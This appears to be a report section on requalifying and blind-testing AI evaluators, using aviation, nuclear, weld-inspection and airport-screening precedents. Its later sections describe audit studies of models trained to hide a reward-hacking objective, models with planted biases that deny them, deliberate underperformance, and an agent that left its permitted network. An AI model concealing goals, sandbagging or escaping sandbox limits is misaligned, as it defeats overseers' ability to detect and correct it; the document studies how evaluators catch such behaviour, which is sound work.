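Knowledge also seems to affect how much people gain from good tools. *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019) links well-organised practices to better care only among doctors who scored well on the recertification exam. If the same is true of evaluation, automated transcript readers and ready-made test suites would most help evaluators who already understand what they are evaluating.

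But people often fail to act on what they know. More than a quarter of the top-scoring internists' patients still received a service that was unlikely to help them. AISI's failure to reconsider internet access before the July incident was also a failure to act on existing knowledge. Repeated testing may also correct only some kinds of mistake. Main and Anderson cite a small study of trainee surgeons on research leave, in which regular assessment reduced errors in following set procedures but not errors of strategy. Evaluators' most serious mistakes, such as choosing the wrong threat to test, are often errors of strategy.

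Judging people by their results would avoid this problem, but it needs far more data than one person produces. Take a hospitalist with 200 patients a year, of whom about 11% die within 30 days. By chance alone, the yearly death rate would vary with a standard error of

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 200) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

which is larger than the whole difference of 1.3 points between the youngest and oldest doctors. It would take about 2,300 patients, or more than 11 years, before a difference of 1.3 points was twice the standard error. Evaluators test far fewer models than that, and nobody records the capabilities they miss, so their results can't be used in this way. Performance tests with known answers, such as those that some industries give their inspectors, need fewer cases because the examiner knows what there was to find.

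Short, frequent questions would still be an easy way to find out whether evaluators have kept up. In spring 2026, for example, an institute could have asked its staff how much a larger token budget raises a recent model's success rate on hacking tasks. Anyone who answered "hardly at all" would have learned within minutes that the answer had changed the previous November. Such questions can only cover what somebody at the institute has already discovered, and they would need updating much more often than questions for doctors, since the outdated answer would have been marked correct on an exam written in 2025.

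## Requalification of pilots and nuclear reactor operators

Airlines and nuclear plants in the United States use simulators that can produce faults on demand to test whether pilots and reactor operators can still do their jobs. A quiz or a record of study hours doesn't show this. Airlines and plants also qualify people for a particular machine, so someone has to decide what happens to the qualification when the machine changes.

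### How airline pilots stay qualified

A US pilot needs a type rating to command a jet, or any other aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds. A type is a family of aircraft that the regulator considers similar enough to fly on one qualification. A captain with 20 years on the Airbus A320 therefore can't command a Boeing 737 until she has trained on it and passed a test, which usually takes weeks.

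The US regulation *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR) requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days, either in the aircraft or in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot's supervision. These must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach in the worst visibility the airline is allowed to land in. The check pilot can ask for further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* notes that relief pilots on international flights routinely keep up their landings in a simulator, and that many domestic pilots had to do so during the pandemic.

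The three-landing rule is easy to follow but doesn't cover most of a pilot's job. A pilot can make all three landings without diagnosing a fault, and the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' retention study diagnosed faults poorly.

Airlines' periodic checks test more of the job. Under LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the aircraft type within the past 12 months. The captain must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six months. First officers need a check or a course at least every 12 months.

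Many large US airlines use the Advanced Qualification Program, an alternative that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves case by case. It includes a "first look", in which pilots attempt selected manoeuvres before any briefing or practice. This tests a faded skill before pilots can relearn it during the examination. An institute could similarly score the first transcript an evaluator reads after a break separately from the rest.

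### How reactor operators stay qualified

The US has about 3,600 licensed operators at nuclear power plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Operator Licensing*. The NRC ties their licences to a machine even more closely than the FAA does for pilots. Under eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, a licence covers one named facility and only the controls listed in the licence. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company.

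Reactor operators go through back-to-back requalification programmes of at most 24 months each. They take a comprehensive written exam, which the NRC describes as biennial, and an annual operating test. In the test, they must interpret alarms and instruments, control the plant in normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of a control-room team.

The regulation also lists 27 operations and faults for operators to practise. They must cover 12 of these every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. A plant can ask the NRC to approve a different programme based on a systematic analysis of the job. The plant must revise that programme according to how its trained staff perform. Operators must also know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

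To keep a licence active, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. The operator must hold a crew position that requires the licence and be responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague doesn't count. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures. A similar rule for AI evaluators would distinguish someone who runs tests and reads transcripts from a manager who only approves the report.

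Operators usually train and take their tests on a simulator that reproduces their own plant's control room and responds as the plant would. If trainees use it for the practice they need to qualify, it must model the plant's most recent load of fuel. The plant must test the simulator throughout its life, correct any discrepancies, and tell NRC inspectors about failures it hasn't fixed. Irregular similarly plans to revalidate hacking scenarios before every run.

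These rules may soon change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) listed the operator rules among those under revision, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September proposal would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible. The separate framework for advanced reactors keeps the 24-month limit on a requalification programme (eCFR).

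### What the pass rates and accidents show

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. Frequent checks may have contributed to this, but better aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control also contributed. Every airline pilot has to requalify, so researchers have no exempt group for comparison, unlike in studies of American internists.

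Failure rates don't settle the matter either. No national failure rate for airline proficiency checks appears to be public, and a low one would be hard to interpret, because an examiner may retrain a pilot during the check and let her repeat a manoeuvre. Suppose, as an illustration, that a check has ten manoeuvres, and that a pilot fails each one 10% of the time at first but only 5% of the time on a second try. The chance of failing at least one at the first attempt is

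1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

but the chance of failing the whole check is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 5%

A regulator who saw only the 5% figure would know that nearly everyone could reach the standard with some coaching, but not how many reached it on the first attempt, which may be the only one they get in an emergency.

Accident investigators have found both weak pilots who eventually passed their checks and competent ones who faced situations the checks hadn't covered. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that he had failed several flight tests before passing them. He was retested after each failure, but the airline had no proper system for monitoring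 pilots who failed repeatedly.

Four months later, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had put the aircraft into a stall that they never recognised. Both co-pilots were qualified for the flight, but French investigators reported that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Their training had covered unreliable speed readings at lower altitudes, where the correct response is different.

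In 2013, Casner and two colleagues tested how much surprise matters by giving 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, such as a stall, in a simulator. The pilots responded quickly and correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were slower, more variable and sometimes wrong when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A pilot who does well at an announced check may therefore do much worse at handling an emergency on an ordinary flight.

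More varied training seems to help pilots handle surprises. In a 2018 study by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, 20 pilots practised handling control problems in a simulator. Half trained on predictable scenarios and half on varied ones that they couldn't anticipate. The second group did better in a later surprise test. The groups were small and the test came soon after training, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasts. From 2019 the FAA required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly with unreliable speed readings, because the 2009 accidents had shown that pilots needed training in both.

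Reactor operators have similar trouble with unfamiliar combinations of faults. In a study at the Halden research reactor in Norway, 14 licensed crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator in a simulator. In the standard version, one crew failed to do so within the time limit. Seven failed when another fault hid the usual signs of the leak, even though they had more time. The crews had trained for this leak, but mostly in scenarios with clear symptoms.

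In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but a misleading instrument reading led the operators to think it had too much. They cut back the emergency water supply, and the core partly melted. A presidential commission found that their training had been inadequate and that their simulator couldn't reproduce the conditions they had faced. A similar sequence had occurred at another plant 18 months earlier without serious damage, but the operators at Three Mile Island hadn't been told what was learned from it.

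According to the Federal Register (1994), rules that took effect in 1987 made simulators a standard part of requalification. At first, operators had to pass an exam run by the NRC to renew their licences. In 1994 the NRC dropped that requirement and concentrated on inspecting the plants' own programmes, so plants now usually write and mark their own operators' requalification exams. Plants know their equipment best, but they also have an incentive to pass their operators. The NRC reviews the results and can give its own exam instead.

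### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots with a type rating for one version of an aircraft may need only differences training to fly another. The FAA has five levels:

| Level | How pilots learn the differences |
|---|---|
| A | Reading written material |
| B | Taking a course with slides, video or a computer |
| C | Practising on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practising manoeuvres on a more capable training device |
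| E | Training in a full simulator or the aircraft, usually for a separate type rating |

A board of FAA specialists chooses the training level after evaluating the aircraft and the manufacturer's proposal. For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, the board chose level B, which let pilots of the previous 737 qualify by taking a computer course. At some airlines, the course lasted an hour or two.

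The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made its nose rise too easily in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but during development extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

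Pilots didn't know about any of this. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it would operate only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS's expansion to lower speeds. The board therefore compared the two aircraft without knowing about one of the most important differences between them. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

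Boeing also had a financial interest in the board's decision. The final report of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. It also cites minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

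In October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS, and the captain had countered it more than 20 times. Indonesia's final report listed contributing causes, including the reliance on one sensor, missing information in manuals and training, and maintenance mistakes. In March 2019 a second faulty reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with 157 people on board.

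The NTSB examined Boeing's assumption that if MCAS wrongly moved the tail, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement. In both accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, so the test had left out most of what made the fault hard to recognise. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, a delay he considered catastrophic.

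More training might not have prevented both accidents. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, cut off power to the tail adjustment and landed safely. Before the second crash, Boeing and the FAA had issued warnings about the hazard. Ethiopia's final report attributed that accident to MCAS and criticised the guidance to pilots. The NTSB and French investigators objected that it covered the crew's actions too briefly, including their failure to control the aircraft's speed. Making the system compare the aircraft's two sensors would have been more reliable than training people to recover from a bad reading.

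When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator, though the 737 versions still share a type rating. It also required new software that compares the sensors' readings. A law passed the next month requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

### Who decides that a new AI model is different enough?

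AI evaluators have no type ratings, and no body like the FAA's board appears to decide when a new model requires new training. The people who run a test usually make that judgement themselves, often within a few days of receiving the model. AISI's delay in reconsidering internet access shows that a capable team can keep following such a judgement after it is out of date, without having decided to keep it.

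A model's name is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Mythos 5.1 did much less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's unsolvable hacking task, but a minor update could just as easily make a model worse. MCAS was unnoticeable on an ordinary flight. Similarly, two models may look identical in short tests and differ only after 20 hours of work or when a task turns out to be impossible.

The developer knows most about what has changed, including the training data, the tools and any new method of training. It also loses time and money if evaluators need two weeks to prepare. To illustrate the conflict, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability. Evaluators trained on its predecessor would find that capability 35% of the time, while new training would raise their chance to 50%. The training therefore reduces the probability of a miss by

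0.10 × (0.50 − 0.35) = 0.015

and is worth its cost if a miss would do more than about 67 times as much harm (1/0.015). A developer that pays for the delay but bears only a tenth of the harm would wait until a miss was about 670 times as harmful. The developer could make this calculation honestly and still provide too little training.

It would make sense to give the decision to someone who isn't working to the release schedule, such as a senior evaluator at another institute, and to require the developer to tell that person about every change that could affect the model's behaviour. Without that information, an independent reviewer would be in much the same position as the FAA's board.

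The reviewer could also run a small experiment to see whether evaluators need training on the new model. In some of its evaluations, the FAA has pilots trained on one version of an aircraft fly another version without further training. Similarly, an institute could have a few evaluators who know the old model test the new one for a day, then compare their findings with those of colleagues who have studied it for a week. If the second group found much more, everyone would need the training. If both groups found the same things, the training might be unnecessary, or a week might have been too short to learn what was new.

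### Training for faults that nobody has listed

A simulator is useful because its designers know which faults to include and roughly how the machine will respond. The NRC can list 27 operations and faults because engineers designed the reactor, and plants have reported problems for decades. Even so, simulators have missed important conditions. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that the software for MAX simulators had not accurately reproduced some flight conditions, reportedly including how hard it was for the Ethiopian crew to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail.

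A new AI model has no such list, because its developer trains it instead of specifying each behaviour. Evaluators test it partly because nobody yet knows what it can do. Testing evaluators more often against a list drawn up for older models would show that they could still find the old problems, but P(cover), the chance that a test covers the new capability, would stay as low as before.

Evaluators can still practise on old models, much as pilots practise in simulators. An institute could keep a model whose behaviour it knows well and ask evaluators to elicit an ability that earlier testers found. It could also show evaluators the transcript of a real incident, such as AISI's in July, up to the point just before the agent left the permitted network, and ask what they would do next. It should vary the exercises, as Landman and colleagues did, by changing which warning signs appear and including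 runs in which nothing goes wrong, so that evaluators don't learn to expect one pattern.

Qualifying evaluators separately for every model would be impractical. If training took six weeks and a major model came out every ten weeks, evaluators would spend 60% of their time requalifying. Reactor operators can learn one plant thoroughly because it may run for 60 years. Evaluators would do better to qualify in methods that apply to many models, such as eliciting hacking ability or reading long transcripts, and take short differences training when a release changes something those methods depend on. Pilots' 90-day rule might suit evaluators better than the reactor operators' two-year cycle, if it required tests of current models. An evaluator who last tested a model in January 2026 would have been out of date by March, when the longest measured time horizon had more than doubled.

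## Blind tests with planted flaws

An evaluator who has tested a current model in the past 90 days may still miss much of what it can do. The most direct way to find out is to give her material with planted flaws, which are faults an examiner has added without telling her where they are. The examiner then counts how many she finds and misses, and how often she reports a fault that isn't there.

### Cracks in reactor welds

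Inspectors at nuclear plants look for cracks in pipes and reactor vessels by sending ultrasound into the metal and interpreting the echoes. A crack can produce much the same echo as a harmless feature of the weld. US rules originally prescribed the equipment, angles and scanning steps, on the assumption that an inspector who followed them would find the cracks.

Blind trials showed that ultrasonic inspection was less reliable than experts believed, as the NRC explains in *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013). The first evidence came from trials that the American Pressure Vessel Research Council ran between 1971 and 1978. An international programme called PISC ran three rounds of trials between 1976 and 1996, and found that performance varied widely with the procedure and the type of flaw, and that the minimum American procedures weren't reliable. Inspectors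 were also missing real cracks, including large ones that were already leaking at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York.

In the early 1980s, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave inspection teams an improved procedure, more effective sensors and training in what the echoes from cracks look like, but the teams did hardly any better in blind tests afterwards. If the researchers had only given a written exam on the new procedure, they might well have concluded that the training had worked.

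In 1989 the American engineering code for reactors added Appendix VIII, which lets inspectors use any ultrasonic procedure that passes a blind test. The procedure is tested first and must detect every flaw in a set that usually contains 30 or more. Each inspector then takes a smaller test without seeing the side of the metal where the cracks are. Exelon, a plant operator, proposed pass marks for one kind of weld in *Implementation of the Performance Demonstration Methods Supplement Ten (10)* (2003). An inspector given ten flawed sections and 15 sound ones would have to find at least eight of the flaws and raise no more than two false alarms.

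Many experienced inspectors fail such tests. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reports in *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) that certified inspectors' first-attempt pass rate was rarely above 50%. Those qualified to look for one common type of crack had to requalify every three years, and on average 57% passed. NRC staff questioned whether inspectors stayed proficient for three years. EPRI suggested annual practice as an alternative to stricter retesting, and federal rules have required eight hours a year of hands-on training with cracked specimens.

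EPRI also reproduces an older assessment of US Air Force inspectors who used fluorescent dye to look for cracks in engine parts. It suggests that regular practice helps. The assessment compared three pairs of inspectors. The two members of each pair worked on the same production line with the same test pieces, but one did this work for most or all of the week, while the other filled in occasionally.

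| Test set | Regular inspector found | Occasional inspector found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 81% | 59% |

Length of experience had no clear relation to performance. The test included only six people, so the regular inspectors may just have been better to begin with, but their better performance agrees with the hospital data on doctors who see many patients.

Test conditions also affected detection. In four inspections with the same materials and processing times, the detection rate rose from 18% under the dimmest lamp to 50% under the brightest. Similarly, an institute that tested evaluators on planted flaws but gave them poor tools could mistake the tools' limitations for the evaluators'.

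### How many planted flaws a test needs

A short test will pass some weak inspectors and fail some good ones. If an inspector finds each flaw independently with probability p, the chance of finding at least m of n flaws is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k flaws from n. The table gives the chance of passing for inspectors with three different detection rates.

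| Pass mark | Finds 50% of flaws | Finds 80% | Finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 74% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 38% | 91% |
| 29 of 29 | about 0% | 0.2% | 23% |

Eight out of ten is a reasonable pass mark for rejecting very poor inspectors without losing good ones. The limit on false alarms makes it much harder to pass by guessing. Someone who flagged half the sections at random would have a 5% chance of finding at least eight of ten flaws, but a 0.4% chance of raising no more than two false alarms in 15 sound sections. The chance of doing both is about 1 in 5,000.

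Repeated attempts weaken the test. If passing requires finding at least eight out of ten flaws, an inspector who finds only 60% of flaws has a 17% chance of passing on one attempt and a 52% chance of passing at least once in four attempts on fresh specimens. The NRC report describes the test as a screen to confirm the skills of people who already have the required training and experience, and recommends that candidates prove they have both before taking it.

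Luck also makes the 57% requalification rate hard to interpret. If the pass mark had been eight out of ten, inspectors who found just over three-quarters of flaws on average would have passed about 57% of the time. Many of those who failed might therefore have been no worse than when they first qualified. To show that their skills had faded, EPRI would have needed to compare detection rates over many flaws instead of counting passes.

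An examiner who wants to show that someone's detection rate is high needs a longer test. A standard method at NASA uses 29 flawed specimens. The number comes from asking how often an inspector with a detection rate of only 90% would find every flaw. That chance is 0.9ⁿ, and it has to be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 planted flaws has shown a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 46 flaws to show the same. Even a good inspector who finds 95% of flaws would fail the 29-flaw version 77% of the time.

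By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who finds eight of ten planted flaws could have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 44% to 97%. At 44%, she would find eight or more only 2.5% of the time, and at 97%, finding eight or fewer would be just as rare. If an institute ranked its evaluators on ten flaws each, the differences in rank would mostly be due to luck.

Comparing two groups takes even more flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting that training had raised the share of flaws evaluators find from 50% to 70%, each group would need about 96 attempts at finding a flaw. Ten evaluators per group with ten flaws each would be enough if the attempts were independent. But if everyone got the same ten flaws, the institute would learn little about whether the training helped evaluators find other flaws.

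### False threats and the effect of rarity

Airports test baggage screeners by planting fake threats in their ordinary work instead of setting a separate exam. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag sees a message that the threat was fake, and a screener who lets it through sees a message that they missed it. Supervisors can measure each screener's detection rate over months, and screeners never know in advance which bags are tests.

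The false threats also give screeners something to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Professionals have the same difficulty. Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell later slipped 100 old breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer normally appears in well under 1% of screening X-rays. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, while six experts who read the same 100 cases in one session missed only 12%.

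Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people don't reliably become worse at telling a target from a harmless object. Instead, they want more evidence before they say that a target is present. Psychologists separate the two with a simple model:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

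false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here d′ measures how well someone can tell targets from other objects, c measures how reluctant they are to report one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d′ is 2 and c is 0, the person misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless images. If c rises to 0.5, misses almost double to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%, even though the person's ability hasn't changed.

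Across the studies, the shift in c was large (1.8 standard deviations) and did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported bigger effects, and Caruso and colleagues couldn't get usable data for more than half of the eligible results. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* adds some evidence on rarer targets from millions of trials of a phone game about airport screening, in which players were very bad at finding the rarest items.

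An exam with many planted flaws will therefore tend to overstate how well people do at work. In Exelon's proposed test, 40% of the sections contained a flaw, far more than an inspector would expect in a working plant. The same problem would arise if an institute gave evaluators ten transcripts and told them that several contained a dangerous act. Such acts were far rarer in Irregular's simulations.

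Researchers have had trouble finding a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to improve detection, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but this also increased false alarms.

Feedback can make people miss more targets when targets stay rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "no target" in studies that told people after every image whether they were right, probably because people were repeatedly told that they were right to find nothing. Planting targets also isn't necessarily the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it raised detection no more than having two people read each X-ray.

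An airport screener who spots fake threats inserted into X-ray images may still miss a real attacker. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got banned items past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Unlike the inserted images, these attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, and the investigators were trying to avoid detection.

Like the airports, an institute could slip transcripts with known problems into its reviewers' normal work. If a reviewer read 200 transcripts a week and 2% were planted, she would see 29 planted ones in a little over seven weeks. Reading a transcript takes much longer than glancing at an X-ray, and nobody appears to have tested whether the rarity of problems in transcripts affects how well reviewers catch them. The institute could find out by varying the share of planted transcripts from month to month.

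### Hidden objectives in AI models

Researchers have begun to plant flaws in AI models and ask people to find them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to get high scores from the software that rates models' answers during training, even where that software rewarded silly things, such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

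The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read its replies. The training data included documents about what the scoring software rated highly, so anyone able to search it had a good chance of finding a clue. Outside evaluators seldom get such access, and this exercise is a reason to think they need it.

It is weak evidence, though. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The success rate is also very uncertain, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, which probably made them more suspicious than evaluators checking a routine release.

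Exercises like this are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents. In July 2025 it reported that an agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations, in four versions each. The models rarely disclosed their planted behaviour when asked. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and set of tools.

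| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that chooses the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from a general-purpose automated auditor | 30.9% |
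| Conversation, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The helpers were other models that wrote a wide range of inputs. Without them, the first three techniques were no better than ordinary conversation. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could make the model continue raw text by itself, the investigator never tried. Human evaluators may also leave a good tool unused if they haven't practised with it.

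The helpers were most useful when they revealed something the investigator wouldn't have thought to ask about. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this through conversation. When a helper made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

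Investigators sometimes misread the evidence. Some transcripts plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators took this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. Another tool, models altered to be honest, often confessed to faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted time following these up.

The scoring was generous, because an investigator could make nine false accusations and still succeed. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would accuse a sound model. Each tool's score comes from 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the runs were independent. But the runs cover only 14 behaviours, so the scores are a much less precise guide to how the tools would do on other behaviours.

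Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise on models that deliberately underperformed, in which conversation alone was not enough to identify them.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

People may become good at finding planted flaws but remain bad at finding real ones. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades. To implant a crack in some reactor welds, they have to cut into the surrounding metal, which changes the echo and can reveal the flaw. Exelon therefore asked to use manufactured flaws for up to 40% of the flaws in its test set, squeezed tightly to reflect sound like real cracks. Other tests included some flaws from pipes that plants had taken out of service.

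Inspection seems to have improved since blind testing began. The NRC report compares trials from 1981, 1985 and 1990 with candidates' results up to 2001, and the candidates did best even when the comparison includes those who failed. Better equipment probably contributed. But inspectors at the North Anna plant in Virginia later missed cracks in a weld, and workers discovered five of them while preparing it for repair. The report also warns that Appendix VIII didn't cover flaws left over from manufacture, and that inspectors have probably mistaken some of these for new cracks, which led to expensive and unnecessary repairs.

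How researchers plant a flaw can matter as much as what the flaw is. The easiest AuditBench models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs with these models, averaged across the tools. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs with models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and received the stronger training. Most tools made investigators worse on this harder group, and none improved their success rate by more than 2.1 points.

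Part of the difference may arise because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the models with the weaker training. Even so, an institute that tested its evaluators only on the easiest models could conclude that a tool was excellent when it was useless on the others. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using many kinds of planted flaw, because nobody knows which will best resemble the faults of future models. They think all of their own planted flaws may be too easy to find, since narrow training can leave clear traces inside a model that a naturally arising fault would not.

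If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, a low score is more informative than a high one. An evaluator who misses half of the planted flaws would probably miss more than half of the real ones. A high score doesn't show how well she would do on a real model, so an institute should use the scores to decide who needs more training, not to assure the public that evaluators miss few flaws.

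Planted flaws also go out of date. The main AuditBench models use Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024, and anyone can read the list of planted behaviours. An evaluator who learned to find faults in a 2024 model may look for the wrong signs in a 2026 one. Examiners can delay this by keeping the planted flaws secret and planting new ones in recent models. They can also use real problems that earlier reviewers missed, such as those in the transcripts Anthropic overlooked in its first search for incidents, if the people being tested haven't read about them.

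An institute could test whether scores on planted flaws predict success with real ones by recording both for each evaluator, counting a real flaw only if colleagues later confirmed it. Confirmed flaws are rare, so this would take a long time. Evaluators who worked on the most troublesome models would also have more to find, so the comparison would be fairer if two evaluators examined the same model without conferring.

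Most of these tests also begin after someone has chosen what people should examine, so they don't measure P(cover), the chance that an evaluator's tasks exercise a given capability. An examiner could measure it by training an unusual but harmless ability into a model, such as reading an invented code, and asking evaluators to plan their tests from scratch. If none of the planned tasks exercised that ability, the evaluators would have missed it at the planning stage. Each ability could be used only once per team, so institutes would benefit from sharing the cost of making them.

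## What rules and institutes now ask of AI evaluators

No regulator appears to require AI evaluators to pass a practical test, blind or otherwise. Existing rules rely mostly on evaluators' education, publications and work history. The European Union has the most detailed rules.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code. The code was published on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed no later version in September 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules for evaluators, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.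 On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying law. It sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company's evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. Appendix 3.4 lists qualifications that would indicate this:

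- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having developed a published method of evaluating that risk, if the method is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is very new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a neighbouring one

These qualifications are only indicative, so a company can accept others. None of them expires, so someone who spent three years testing models for hacking ability and then moved into management in 2024 would still qualify in 2030. The code does set deadlines elsewhere. For example, companies must check at least every six months which people and software can access the parameters of an unreleased model.

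The list also gives a lot of weight to credentials that are weak evidence of current performance. Years of experience poorly predicted both who would find security flaws in code and which doctors had fallen behind. A published evaluation method is better evidence of skill at testing, but its author may have designed it for models that no longer matter.

The code guards against outdated methods more effectively than it ensures that evaluators keep their knowledge current. Evaluators must use "state-of-the-art" elicitation, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what is merely good. They must also draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. An evaluator who still capped models at 2 million tokens in late 2026 would probably fail this requirement, whatever her qualifications, but she and the company that hired her might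 not know that the standard had changed.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, but Irregular usually has only two or three. With 20 business days, evaluators could spend several days learning how a new model behaves before scoring it.

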